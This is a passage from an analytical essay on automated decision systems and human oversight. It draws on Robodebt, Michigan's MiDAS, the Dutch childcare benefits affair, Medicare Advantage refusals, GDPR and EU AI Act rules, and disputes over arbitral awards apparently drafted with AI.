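Averaging also understates what Mia earned while she was working, but this doesn't help her because she wasn't claiming then. A 10% penalty would bring the demand to $6,435.

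Another recipient, Tom, might have earned $1,000 in every fortnight of the year and hidden it while claiming benefits. He really does owe $5,850. His annual income, benefit payments and reported earnings are identical to Mia's, so the software can't tell them apart, just as the dates alone don't show how Anna differs from Ben. Only payslips or a call to the employer would show the difference.

Mia's working pattern is common among people who need benefits. An expert who reported to the later public inquiry explained in Austaxpolicy that averaging works especially badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

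Officials had some idea of the effect before the system started. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an internal analysis found that averaging increased debts by 13.06%. That figure is an average across people with very different work patterns. Averaging would cause no error for someone with steady wages, but Mia's entire debt is false.

### Who took the officials out

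Australia had averaged welfare recipients' income before Robodebt, but on a small scale. According to extracts from the inquiry's report, reprinted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, compliance officers used to examine each file, talk to the recipient and seek information from employers. They averaged income only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient agreed that the result matched their actual earnings. This crude method was fairly safe because officers judged when it fitted the facts.

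Manual review was slow. In November 2014, an official at the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, wrote that it could review about 30,000 of the riskiest cases that year. Comparing its records with tax data had produced 866,857 possible mismatches over three years, which would take almost 29 years to review at that rate. She described a new method that would calculate debts "without verification from employers". Her manager expected it to save nearly $1 billion over four years.

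Officials removed the human check from the process, and ministers approved the plan in March 2015. Policy staff at a second department, Social Services, had already advised that averaging was inconsistent with the law and that they couldn't see how anyone would defend the resulting debts in a tribunal. The proposal ministers saw did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had engaged in corrupt conduct by misleading Social Services staff while the proposal was being prepared. It made a similar finding against another official for misleading the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. It cleared the other four people it investigated.

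Under the new process, recipients had to disprove the debt. If they didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that might be five years old, the software used the average. An unanswered question had to count for one side or the other, and the department made it count against the recipient, which is the same design choice as the missing tick in Anna's form.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia judge put the unlawful debts at no less than $1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly $4,000 each. The government collected about $751 million of that from 381,000 of them.

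Applying the method consistently increased the harm in two ways. A compliance officer who averaged carelessly could hurt only the people on one caseload, whereas Robodebt reached everyone whose records didn't match and who couldn't explain why. Consistency also made the system look as if it was working, because managers counted completed reviews and savings, and both rose. According to the extracts in Self Employed Australia, a pilot had indicated that 60% of the planned reviews would produce probably inaccurate debts, but the department went ahead.

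People who appealed could win, but their wins made little difference to anyone else. By the end of May 2017, a tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 cases. The government neither appealed nor changed the system. The Federal Court of Australia pointed out that the government could have avoided much of the hardship by accepting those decisions, or by taking one to a court that could settle the question for everybody.

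### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Robodebt claimed that people owed money. Michigan's system went further and found them guilty of fraud.

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013 to check for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. Claimants who later sued in federal court (*Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*) alleged that the system spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual income. They also alleged that it sent questionnaires to online accounts that many former claimants no longer opened, and treated anyone who didn't answer within ten days as having committed fraud. The penalty could be four times the benefits in dispute.

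Fraud normally requires an intention to deceive. A program can't observe intention, so its designers have to choose something it can observe. According to the claimants, this was a mismatch followed by no reply. Someone who had started a new job and stopped checking an old account would also fit that description.

When the software made a finding alone, staff did not check it before it took effect. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) dates the end of this practice to August 2015. The agency promised that autumn to have employees double-check the results, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The following spring, state auditors still found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better.

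The agency then went back over its old decisions. In May 2017 it was working through about 28,000 fraud cases and had reversed 47.5% of those reviewed that year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Robert Charette gave fuller totals in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018:

| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share found wrong |
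|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The error rate was about half as high where staff took part, which is consistent with human checks helping. But the agency didn't assign cases at random, so staff may have received stronger cases. Even with staff involved, 44% of fraud accusations were wrong, which makes their involvement a poor safeguard. If staff saw the same averaged earnings and unanswered questionnaire as the automated system, they had little reason to reach a different conclusion.

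### Dutch parents, software and a court

Software was only part of the Dutch childcare benefits affair, which people often describe as an algorithm scandal. It influenced which parents the tax authority investigated, but a legal rule, enforced by people, determined how much those parents lost.

From 2013, the tax authority selected applications for checking with a risk-scoring model that took into account, among other things, whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications themselves, but according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they could not see why an application had scored highly.

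The repayment rule was a separate problem, because the tax authority read the law as all or nothing. Parents received an allowance in advance and had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. Suppose the bill is €12,000 and the allowance covers €10,000, but the parents can prove that they paid only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000. They have accounted for about 96% of the bill. Under a proportionate rule, their allowance would fall to about €9,583 and they would repay about €417. Under the tax authority's reading, they had to repay the whole €10,000.

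On these figures, the rule made the repayment 24 times as large. Scrapping the risk model would have removed one source of discrimination, but a family suspected after a neighbour's tip-off would still have owed €10,000. If the tax authority had kept the model and dropped the all-or-nothing rule, it would still have investigated some families unfairly, but most could have afforded the repayment.

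The courts did not protect them either. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted the all-or-nothing reading for years. In October 2019 it reversed itself and held that the existing law allowed a proportionate repayment. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), the report of a parliamentary inquiry in December 2020, criticised parliament, the government and the administrative courts. The government resigned the next month.

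Having people decide cases therefore doesn't guarantee flexibility. Dutch officials and judges could talk to parents, read their letters and see that €10,000 was out of all proportion to a missing €500. Most applied the rule anyway, because their superiors or a higher court had told them what it meant. Lower courts largely followed the Council of State, as they should. A binding interpretation from the top court applies in every court below it, much as a line of code applies to every claim.

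A judge who thinks a precedent is wrong can say so in a judgment, and a lawyer can use that in the next appeal. Compliance staff at Human Services complained too, but the software kept sending demands.

### Why a shared mistake looks like order

Suppose an agency has 100 officials who each decide 100 claims a month. One clause in a new rule is hard to read, and each official has a 5% chance of misreading it, independently of the others. About five officials will misread it, and they will wrongly decide about 500 of the month's 10,000 claims.

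Suppose instead that one program decides all the claims, and its author has the same 5% chance of misreading the clause. The expected number of wrong decisions is still 500 a month, but there is a 95% chance that the clause causes no errors and a 5% chance that it causes 10,000 a month.

The officials' mistakes are also easier to notice. If five of them refuse a type of claim that the other 95 accept, the five stand out in the monthly figures. When some officials award too much and others too little (the noise described earlier), their mistakes partly cancel out in the agency's total spending. Each successful appeal corrects one decision and may lead somebody to look at that official's other cases.

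When the program is wrong, claimants who compare results find no difference, as with the awards that were all £200 too low. No office has an unusual refusal rate, and staff who check a decision against the program's specification will find that it complies. This looks like a well-run system to a manager, who may take the complaints for the usual grumbling from people who lost, particularly if only a small share of those affected appeal.

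The comparison exaggerates how independently people decide, as the Dutch case shows. Officials learn from the same manual and copy each other's shortcuts. If half of them rely on one badly written page of guidance, their mistakes will look much like the program's. Their decisions usually still vary to some extent, though, and that variation gives an agency a warning that it would otherwise have to create on purpose.

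An agency can have two teams translate the rule into code separately, compare their programs on the same claims, and send any disagreements to a lawyer. This helps less than it might seem. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) tested 27 programs written separately to the same specification and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than independent mistakes would explain. If both teams are told to average annual income, as Robodebt did, both programs will make the same error and the comparison will not reveal it.

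### When one correction can reach everyone

However, central systems have a large advantage in how easily they can be checked and corrected. Caputo argues that an agency can evaluate a system once and use the results across many decisions, so the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the number of cases. The same reasoning applies to corrections. If five officials make the same mistake, someone has to identify and retrain each of them, and a sixth may make it next year, whereas changing one line of a program can correct the mistake in every later case.

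Whether this advantage outweighs the danger depends mostly on how long the mistake lasts. Suppose it takes a year to find and retrain the officials who misread the clause. The five of them make 6,000 wrong decisions in that time. For the program, the expected number is 500 for each month before somebody finds the error:

| Time to find and fix the program's error | Expected wrong decisions |
|---|---|
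| 3 months | 1,500 |
| 12 months | 6,000 |
| 52 months | 26,000 |

An agency that fixes errors in its central rules within a few months can reasonably claim that software is safer than its officials. Robodebt lasted about 52 months, which is too long to support that claim.

Monitoring has to include audits that check evidence outside the case file, such as the calls to claimants described earlier. Testing whether Robodebt correctly divided income by the number of fortnights would have found no errors, but comparing a few debts with payslips would have revealed the problem. Because a shared mistake affects so many cases, a small sample can reveal it. If 60% of debts are wrong, a sample of 20 has a more than 99.9% chance of containing at least five wrong ones.

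Caputo proposes a "Model and System Dossier" that would record each system's purpose, evaluations, monitoring and versions. Courts would then defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards. This would be much better than having no record, but Robodebt suggests a serious weakness in deferring to such audits. In April 2017, after officials had misled him, the Ombudsman reported that the system complied with the law. The government resumed it and kept it running for another two and a half years. A court that deferred to that review would have made the mistake harder to correct. Deference is safe only if auditors can get the original legal advice and raw case files themselves and claimants can still challenge the auditors' findings.

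Appeals are another source of outside evidence if somebody collects the results. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended setting up a system to bring legally significant tribunal decisions to senior officials' attention, and publishing important first-instance rulings. It also wanted agencies to disclose their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. An expert who could read Robodebt's rules would have quickly found the averaging.

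**A power to halt the system** matters because the people who run it may not want to find out that it is making mistakes. Human Services paused Robodebt in January 2017, but only while it made improvements, and the expected savings gave it a strong reason to restart. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme suggested a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions. That body would also need the power to stop a system, or at least to stop it from collecting money.

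A simple trigger could help. If a tribunal rejected the same method three times, the agency would have to either take one of the cases to a higher court or suspend the method until it had a ruling. This would have forced a decision on Robodebt long before the 29th loss. The agency would sometimes suspend a lawful method for a few months, which would delay revenue but rarely ruin anybody. Suspending a system that pays benefits could leave families with nothing, so it would be safer to keep paying on the last accepted basis while people examine the rule.

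Caputo also proposes that agencies go through a formal process when an update to a system amounts to changing the rule it applies. This would guard against the overnight reversals that a change of model can bring. But if an urgent correction has to wait for six months of consultation, the faulty version keeps running. An agency could avoid this by suspending the faulty part immediately and consulting only on what replaces it.

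**Reopening past decisions** is the condition that institutions are most likely to neglect. Correcting the program does not help people it has already wrongly decided against. The agency can find them only if it recorded which version of the program decided each case and which facts it used. It should then contact them and correct the results without waiting for them to apply, since many will have accepted the original decision as right.

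Australia withdrew the debts based on averaged income and promised refunds, but working out who was owed what took a lot of work. The class action covered about 648,000 people. About 202,000 of them received no money from its $112 million settlement, largely because officials had based their debts on payslips or bank statements instead of averages. An accounting firm had to verify the categories. In September 2025, nearly six years after it stopped averaging, the government agreed to pay a further $475 million.

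Deadlines for suing can prevent people from being compensated for an automated system's mistakes, as they did in Michigan, where the state had seized people's wages and tax refunds. The State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) explains that a 2019 ruling limited the class action to people who first had money taken on or after 9 March 2015, about 17 months after MiDAS began running. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024) reports that roughly 3,000 people shared the $20 million settlement that a court approved in January 2024. The agency's own review had reversed many times that number of findings. An agency that made the same mistake in every case has a weak claim to the protection of a time limit, because most of the people it harmed could not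 have known about the mistake.

Institutions should usually reopen past decisions only in people's favor. If a benefits program has overpaid 10,000 people through no fault of theirs, the agency can correct the amount from next month without reclaiming the earlier overpayments. Otherwise its correction becomes another mass demand for money that people have already spent, which is how Robodebt began. If a marketplace's program wrongly refused refunds to 5,000 buyers, the marketplace should pay them from its own funds, as it could with Anna, instead of charging their sellers a year later.

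People affected by Robodebt told the Federal Court of Australia about anxiety, hardship and the shame of being called welfare cheats. One mother said that her son had killed himself after the government demanded a debt she believed he didn't owe. Refunds with interest can't repair such harm, which is a strong reason to test a new rule on a few hundred people before applying it to everyone. Robodebt had such a pilot, but no result was fixed in advance that would have obliged the department to stop.

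## How a party can reach a human decider

Under Robodebt, people who wanted an official to look at their payslips generally had to ask. When software decides a case, a party can reach a human decider in three ways. She can appeal afterwards, rely on a law that entitles her to human involvement, or refuse consent beforehand if she is asked for it.

### Why 9,200 mistakes survive the appeals

Suppose an agency's software refuses 100,000 claims, 10,000 of them wrongly. Of the people wrongly refused, 8% appeal, as do 1% of those rightly refused. That makes 800 appeals with merit and 900 without. If the officials who hear them always decide correctly, 47% of appeals succeed. The agency corrects 800 mistakes and leaves the other 9,200 in place.

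Of all refusals, 10% are wrong, and appeals reduce that only to 9.2%. The 47% is therefore not proof that the appeals process works, nor does it mean that nearly half of all refusals are wrong.

Nobody can work back from the appeal figures to the number of mistakes, either. These two agencies each refuse 100,000 claims and publish identical statistics:

| | Wrong refusals | Share of those people who appeal | Appeals | Appeals that succeed | Mistakes left |
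|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agency | 10,000 | 8% | 1,700 | 47% | 9,200 |
| Second agency | 2,000 | 40% | 1,700 | 47% | 1,200 |

Only an audit of people who did not appeal would reveal the difference.

One reason so few people appeal is that the effort can outweigh the likely gain. If Anna thinks she has a 10% chance of getting her £80 back, an appeal is worth £8 to her, which hardly justifies an evening of finding documents. Appeals also have their own deadline, so people with the best excuses for missing the first deadline are often the least able to appeal. A buyer who is still in hospital, for example, may miss the second one too.

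An institution can make appealing easier, for instance with a button marked "ask a person to look at this". Suppose the button raises appeal rates fivefold, to 40% for wrong decisions and 5% for correct ones. The agency then hears 8,500 appeals and corrects 4,000 mistakes, leaving 6,000 uncorrected. At £40 an appeal, its costs rise from £68,000 to £340,000, but each corrected mistake still costs £85 because both kinds of appeal have increased in the same proportion.

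That won't last if chatbots start filing an appeal for everyone the software refuses. The agency would then hear 100,000 appeals at a cost of £4 million, or £400 for each mistake it corrects. That is still reasonable if a wrong refusal costs somebody £500, but the agency would need enough staff to hear the appeals.

### Refused treatment under Medicare Advantage

American health insurance shows the same pattern on a much larger scale. Medicare Advantage plans are private, federally funded insurance plans that cover mostly older people. A patient usually needs the insurer's approval before expensive treatment. Insurers use software, including AI, for some of this work, but the published figures do not show how many refusals the software produced.

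KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those. That comes to about 380,000 reversals, while about 3.6 million refusals were not appealed.

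If we count every reversal as a mistake, at least 9% of all refusals were mistaken. If the unchallenged refusals were as weak as the challenged ones, the figure would be 81%. This range is too wide for us to judge whether the system works acceptably or very badly. Some reversals happen because a doctor sends a document that was missing the first time, so the insurer may have been right to refuse on the file it had.

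Newer figures don't narrow the range. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of non-urgent requests and reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed. The apparent rise in refusals and fall in reversals may not be real, because the 2025 figures cover only insurers with 69% of the enrolled patients and leave urgent requests out of the appeals data. Federal rules did not require insurers to publish the number of appeals, so the figures don't show how many refusals went unchallenged.

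Medicare Advantage has a feature worth copying. If an insurer upholds its own refusal on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Federal inspectors have suggested that this encourages insurers to review first appeals more carefully. Insurers reversed only 47% of appealed refusals in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Neither has automatic outside review, but their patients and treatments also differ from Medicare Advantage's, so the comparison is only suggestive. Automatic review also doesn't help people who never appeal, who are the great majority of those refused. A benefits agency could start it one step earlier, by automatically sending a second official every refusal that might make a family lose its home.

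Federal rules also govern insurers' initial decisions. Since the 2024 plan year, Medicare Advantage insurers may not apply stricter coverage criteria than traditional Medicare. When they decide whether treatment is medically necessary, they must consider the patient's own medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. The agency that runs Medicare explained in February 2024 that insurers may use an algorithm to help them decide, but may not let it base the decision on a larger data set instead of the patient's individual facts. A doctor or other qualified professional must also review any refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it.

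Under the rules, then, software alone should never refuse a patient treatment as medically unnecessary. Yet the share of requests refused rose from 6.4% in 2023 to 7.7% in the first year of the new rules, and insurers still reversed more than 80% of the refusals that people appealed. A different mix of requests could explain the rise, so these figures don't prove the rules failed. But a duty to consider individual circumstances is hard to enforce if nobody can tell how closely the reviewer looked at the case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at another American insurer, Cigna, had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account.

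### When a credit score is the decision

European law gives people a more general right. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a person has the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still use such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side of the story and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

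Vos mentions Article 22 in a note to his 2026 lecture as a further source of uncertainty about AI decisions. A refused pension has legal effects, but a refused £80 refund might or might not be significant enough for the article to apply. The word "solely" is a bigger problem, because it could be read as letting an organisation escape Article 22 by having somebody click "approve". European data protection authorities have rejected this reading. Under their guidance, human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the person has the authority and competence to change it and considers all the relevant data. A Dutch appeal court took a similar view in 2023 when it found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to block drivers was little more than symbolic.

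The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A bank refused an applicant a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave her only a general outline because it regarded the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it had just supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision to refuse the loan.

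In December 2023 the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. If the score were only a preparatory step, the applicant would have nobody to question, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score and SCHUFA could say the bank had made the decision. In a later case, about a mobile phone contract for €10 a month, the court added that the person can demand an intelligible explanation of how the company used her data to reach the result.

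An official who approves nearly every machine draft is in a similar position to the bank, so the SCHUFA ruling might bring some draft-and-review arrangements under Article 22. This is uncertain because the ruling dealt with two separate companies, while a benefits agency both runs the software and employs the official. The court also set no numerical threshold for "strongly". A 96% approval rate wouldn't prove strong reliance, since an official who judges independently would also approve good drafts. The experiment with randomly assigned drafts described earlier would be better evidence. If swapping the draft changes the claimant's chance of winning by 40 percentage points, it is hard to argue that the official decides independently.

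### What the law asks of the reviewer

The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the use of software to evaluate or predict something about a person. Organisations may generally make significant decisions this way, with tighter limits on using sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let her respond, obtain human intervention and contest it.

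The Act does not define "meaningful", although ministers can do so by regulation. Spending 1.2 seconds on a case surely fails the test. An official who spends 15 minutes on a well-written draft without opening the file is harder to classify. He may have thought carefully about everything he saw, but he could not have noticed a fact the draft left out.

The test can also leave a party who gets a poor reviewer worse off than one who gets no reviewer. If software refuses Anna's claim outright and the decision is significant enough, she can demand that a human look at it. If an official skims the draft first and the marketplace persuades a court that his involvement was meaningful, she has no such right. The same problem arises under the GDPR. The simplest fix would be to let people ask for a new human decision whenever software decided or drafted the first one, without having to prove what the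 first official did.

The EU's AI Act (Article 6 and an annex) classes AI systems as high-risk if they help a court research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. The same applies to AI used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution, which includes arbitration and mediation. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Courts and other users must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU has postponed all these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

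Article 14 describes what an overseer must be able to do, but it doesn't oblige him to open the file in any particular case. An arbitrator with full power to reverse a draft could approve 1,000 in a row, and a party would struggle to show that the system was badly designed. According to Vos, Article 14 also doesn't ban machines from advising judges on the decision itself. The Act's preamble says that final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity, but a preamble guides interpretation and imposes no duty of its own.

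Article 6 also exempts some software that does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not materially influence the outcome. Suppliers of tools that summarise case files will presumably want to use this exemption, and they may often be entitled to it, but not when a summary omits the hospital or the phone call. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in certain decisions about them. The explanation could help a party work out what to complain about, but it would not identify who handles complaints.

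Under Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, users have at least six months to complain free of charge if a platform removes their content, suspends their account or restricts their payments because of what they posted. Small platforms are exempt. Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide these complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means.

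This wouldn't help Anna, whose complaint is about a late parcel, but it would help her seller if the marketplace suspended his account over a listing. Even then, a person might not read his complaint. "Supervision" could mean that an employee approves each result, or that a manager checks a hundred of them a week while software handles the rest. If he loses, he can take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision does not bind the platform.

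### Vos, Birss and Sumption on machine judges

All these laws are written for cases where someone other than the parties has already chosen to use software. Consent lets the parties choose instead, and Vos made it the dividing line in his August 2026 lecture. He sees no objection in principle to competent commercial parties agreeing to a process like the American Arbitration Association's, and he expects litigants to come to trust machine decisions once these prove as reliable as human ones.

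Vos's main legal argument against imposing a machine's decision on somebody who objects is that Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal", which he thinks an AI can probably never be. He acknowledges that some people disagree. He also argues, more cautiously, that even if an AI could be such a tribunal, the right to a human decision is so entrenched in criminal, civil, family and administrative cases that only legislation could remove it. Parliament would then have to decide, for instance, whether to keep a final appeal to a human judge in every case.

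Article 6 of the Convention probably leaves more room for software than Vos's first argument suggests. The European Court of Human Rights has long accepted that an official who is not independent can make the first decision if a proper court can fully review it. A state could therefore let software refuse a pension claim if the claimant can appeal to a human tribunal. This may be legally sufficient, but if only 8% of people with good cases appeal, the tribunal will not review the other 92% of those cases.

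Vos (2025) also said in *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls* that we should consider whether and how to amend the Convention to protect people in the machine age. Briggs (2026), who regards the whole question as one for voters, wants the courts to work out soon what the human parts of the process contribute to the rule of law, before those parts erode.

Sir Colin Birss, who is about to succeed Vos, takes a stricter line on what judges may do. In his October 2026 position statement, quoted by Legal Cheek, he says that AI must not determine a case's outcome "or displace judicial reasoning, analysis or discretion". That sentence makes no exception for parties who consent. It also seems to bar a judge from reaching her own conclusion and then adopting the software's reasons for it, a practice many people would accept.

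The position statement on AI covers judges but not arbitrators or online marketplaces, so two companies can still agree privately to have a machine decide their dispute. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026) explains that the courts are already piloting AI to summarise documents and transcribe hearings. A central steering group oversees the tools and hears any concerns about them. This oversight should keep badly tested software out of court, but a losing party can't use it to find out how carefully the judge checked a particular summary.

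Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, objects to machine judges for reasons that would still apply with consent. According to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, he argues that "the work of a judge can never be impersonal", because judging depends on a judge's impressions and moral and emotional responses as well as analytical logic. He also argues that AI cannot empathise with people and their failings.

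This may not be an advantage in every case. A judge's impression of a witness may reflect insight, but the witness's accent may also influence it. The argument is strongest where the law requires a moral judgment, such as whether refusing Anna would be an undeserved hardship, and weakest where the judge only has to compare two numbers, such as 35 and 30.

Sumption also predicts that people will not accept defeat by a machine as readily as defeat by a person. There is some evidence for this. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that Americans rated imagined proceedings as fairer before a human judge than before an AI judge. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave reasons that people could follow. Participants seemed to prefer human judges mostly because they expected more accurate and thorough decisions, and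 much less because they expected to be understood. If so, their preference could fade as software improves, as Vos expects. But the participants had not just lost a real case, and people who have may feel differently.

### Agreeing because the queue is a year long

Vos asks for "freely and fully informed consent", and both adverbs cause difficulty in ordinary consumer disputes.

Most people agree to a company's dispute process by ticking a box when they open an account, long before any dispute. In England, the Arbitration Act 1996 makes a standard term that commits a consumer to arbitration automatically unfair for claims of up to £5,000. A clause sending Anna's £80 dispute to a machine arbitrator would not bind her, and she could still bring a small claim in court. Rosa's roofing business would not have this protection if she worked in England.

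American courts are more willing to enforce these terms, but within limits. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (2026) refused to enforce a clause that let an arbitrator decide whether the arbitration agreement was valid. The company had hidden the clause in its terms of service, and the clause incorporated arbitration rules that could change later. The case concerned a procedure for handling claims in batches, not AI. But a clause that let a company replace its arbitrators with software at any time would have the same two faults, and might surprise people more.

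Consent given under pressure may not count, even if the clause is clear. Claudia Pechstein, a speed skater, had to accept arbitration by a sports tribunal or give up professional competition. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2018 that she had not freely chosen it, so the arbitration had to offer the protections of Article 6. A seller who earns her living on one large marketplace has a similar choice. If Vos is right that an AI cannot be an independent and impartial tribunal, the seller's signature on a machine arbitration clause would not be enough for the marketplace to satisfy Article 6.

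Even without a clause, a long queue puts pressure on litigants to accept a machine's decision. Vos expects them to choose a decision from a machine in minutes, at little or no cost, over waiting months or years for a judge. Suppose a claimant is owed £2,000 and has a 70% chance of winning before a judge but only 55% before the software. Her expected award is £1,400 from the judge and £1,100 from the software. But the judge will take 41 weeks, the median wait for a small claim, and she is behind with her rent, so she may sensibly choose the software. Forbidding that choice would be wrong, because it would leave her with only the queue. The government would also be wrong to count her choice as evidence that people are happy with machine judges, particularly if it made the queue long by hiring too few human ones.

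A court could measure how many parties consent to automated adjudication because of the wait for a judge by offering a randomly chosen group a human decision within two weeks and everyone else the usual wait. If 80% choose the software when a human decision takes 41 weeks, but only 30% do when it takes two, then most of those who agreed under the longer wait did so because of the delay. The court would have to hire some judges for the experiment, which is perhaps the main reason to doubt that any court will run it.

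"Fully informed" means that the parties should know how the software treats cases like theirs. If it applies deadlines as strictly as the models in the experiments described earlier, Anna's seller has good reason to propose it and Anna has good reason to refuse. Consent can then help sort cases, because a party who knows that her facts are unusual can insist on a person. Ben will also insist on a person, hoping for a lenient official, so the marketplace can't assume that everyone who refuses the software has a good reason. The marketplace would still learn more from these refusals than from a confidence score based on two dates.

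For a choice between software and a human decider to work, the institution has to ask people after the dispute has arisen, when they know what it is about. It should tell them the waiting time for each option and how often each accepts excuses like theirs. Refusing the software should cost nothing beyond the ordinary fee. The institution also needs their answer before anyone sees the software's decision, because otherwise only the winner will agree to it.

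### A Roblox paragraph and an award nobody reviewed

Some parties agree to a human arbitrator and later suspect that a machine decided their case. John LaPaglia, who bought computer games on Valve's Steam platform, claimed in arbitration that anticompetitive conduct had made him overpay by about $3,267. The arbitrator heard his case with those of 22 other people and rejected it in January 2025. LaPaglia asked a federal court to set the award aside, partly because he believed the arbitrator had let AI make the decision.

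LaPaglia had thin evidence that the arbitrator had used AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence"* (2025) quotes the court papers. The award included statements that nobody had made in the hearing, including that Roblox, a children's game, appealed to players with horror elements. A law clerk for LaPaglia's lawyer showed that paragraph to ChatGPT, which answered that AI had probably written it. But language models are unreliable at identifying machine-written text, and people also put wrong and unsupported facts into decisions. Valve replied that another arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's lawyer in the arbitration for citing cases that AI had invented.

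In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), the US District Court for the Southern District of California never reached the question, because the judge dismissed the case on 9 December 2025 as not belonging in federal court. To be heard there, a dispute between citizens of different states has to involve more than $75,000, and the award was for $0. Even tripled, LaPaglia's damages came to $9,800, so he would have needed over $65,000 in legal fees to reach the threshold. The judge held that she couldn't count the fees anyway, because she could look only at the request to set aside the award and not at the claim behind it. According to Valve, a state court in Washington had already confirmed the award in June.

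Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that observers regard LaPaglia's case as the first court challenge over whether AI drafting can invalidate an award. Its dismissal leaves that question open in the United States. A Supreme Court ruling since then may help a few later claimants. *Feliu Case Summaries June 2026* (Feliu, 2026) explains that when a federal court pauses a lawsuit for arbitration, it may also hear a challenge to the resulting award. Someone who sues in federal court first can therefore return there to challenge the award. LaPaglia, by contrast, had filed his claim directly with the American Arbitration Association.

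The Quebec Superior Court went further in April 2026, when it annulled an arbitral award in a dispute over CAD 1,225,000 that a health authority allegedly owed a clinic. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported annulment of an award because of AI-generated reasoning. The arbitrator had dismissed the claim because it missed a 90-day deadline in the contract, but none of the legal authorities he cited existed. He told a journalist that he had decided the case and written the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he didn't check. The court concluded that he had improperly delegated his decision-making.

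The judge did not say that AI use alone invalidates an award. A reasoned decision can stand despite "minimal or peripheral" AI use. The parties don't need an expert to prove that an arbitrator used AI. Invented authorities at the core of the reasoning were enough here.

This evidence will become scarcer as the software improves. If the Quebec arbitrator's account is true, he decided the case himself, and a court set aside his award because the tool invented its sources. Another arbitrator could let a better system decide everything, sign an award with accurate citations and leave no sign of having done so. Courts that look for fabricated cases will mostly catch careless arbitrators, who are not always the ones who delegated the decision.

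The law on who can be an arbitrator also varies. Mayer Brown points out that in France only a natural person can act as an arbitrator, so a party might defeat an award made entirely by a machine there. In England, the challenger has to show a serious irregularity that caused substantial injustice, so the challenge could fail if the tribunal would have reached the same result without the invented cases. English law also bars objections from a party who could have discovered the problem earlier with reasonable diligence, unless the tribunal itself introduced the invented cases in its final award.

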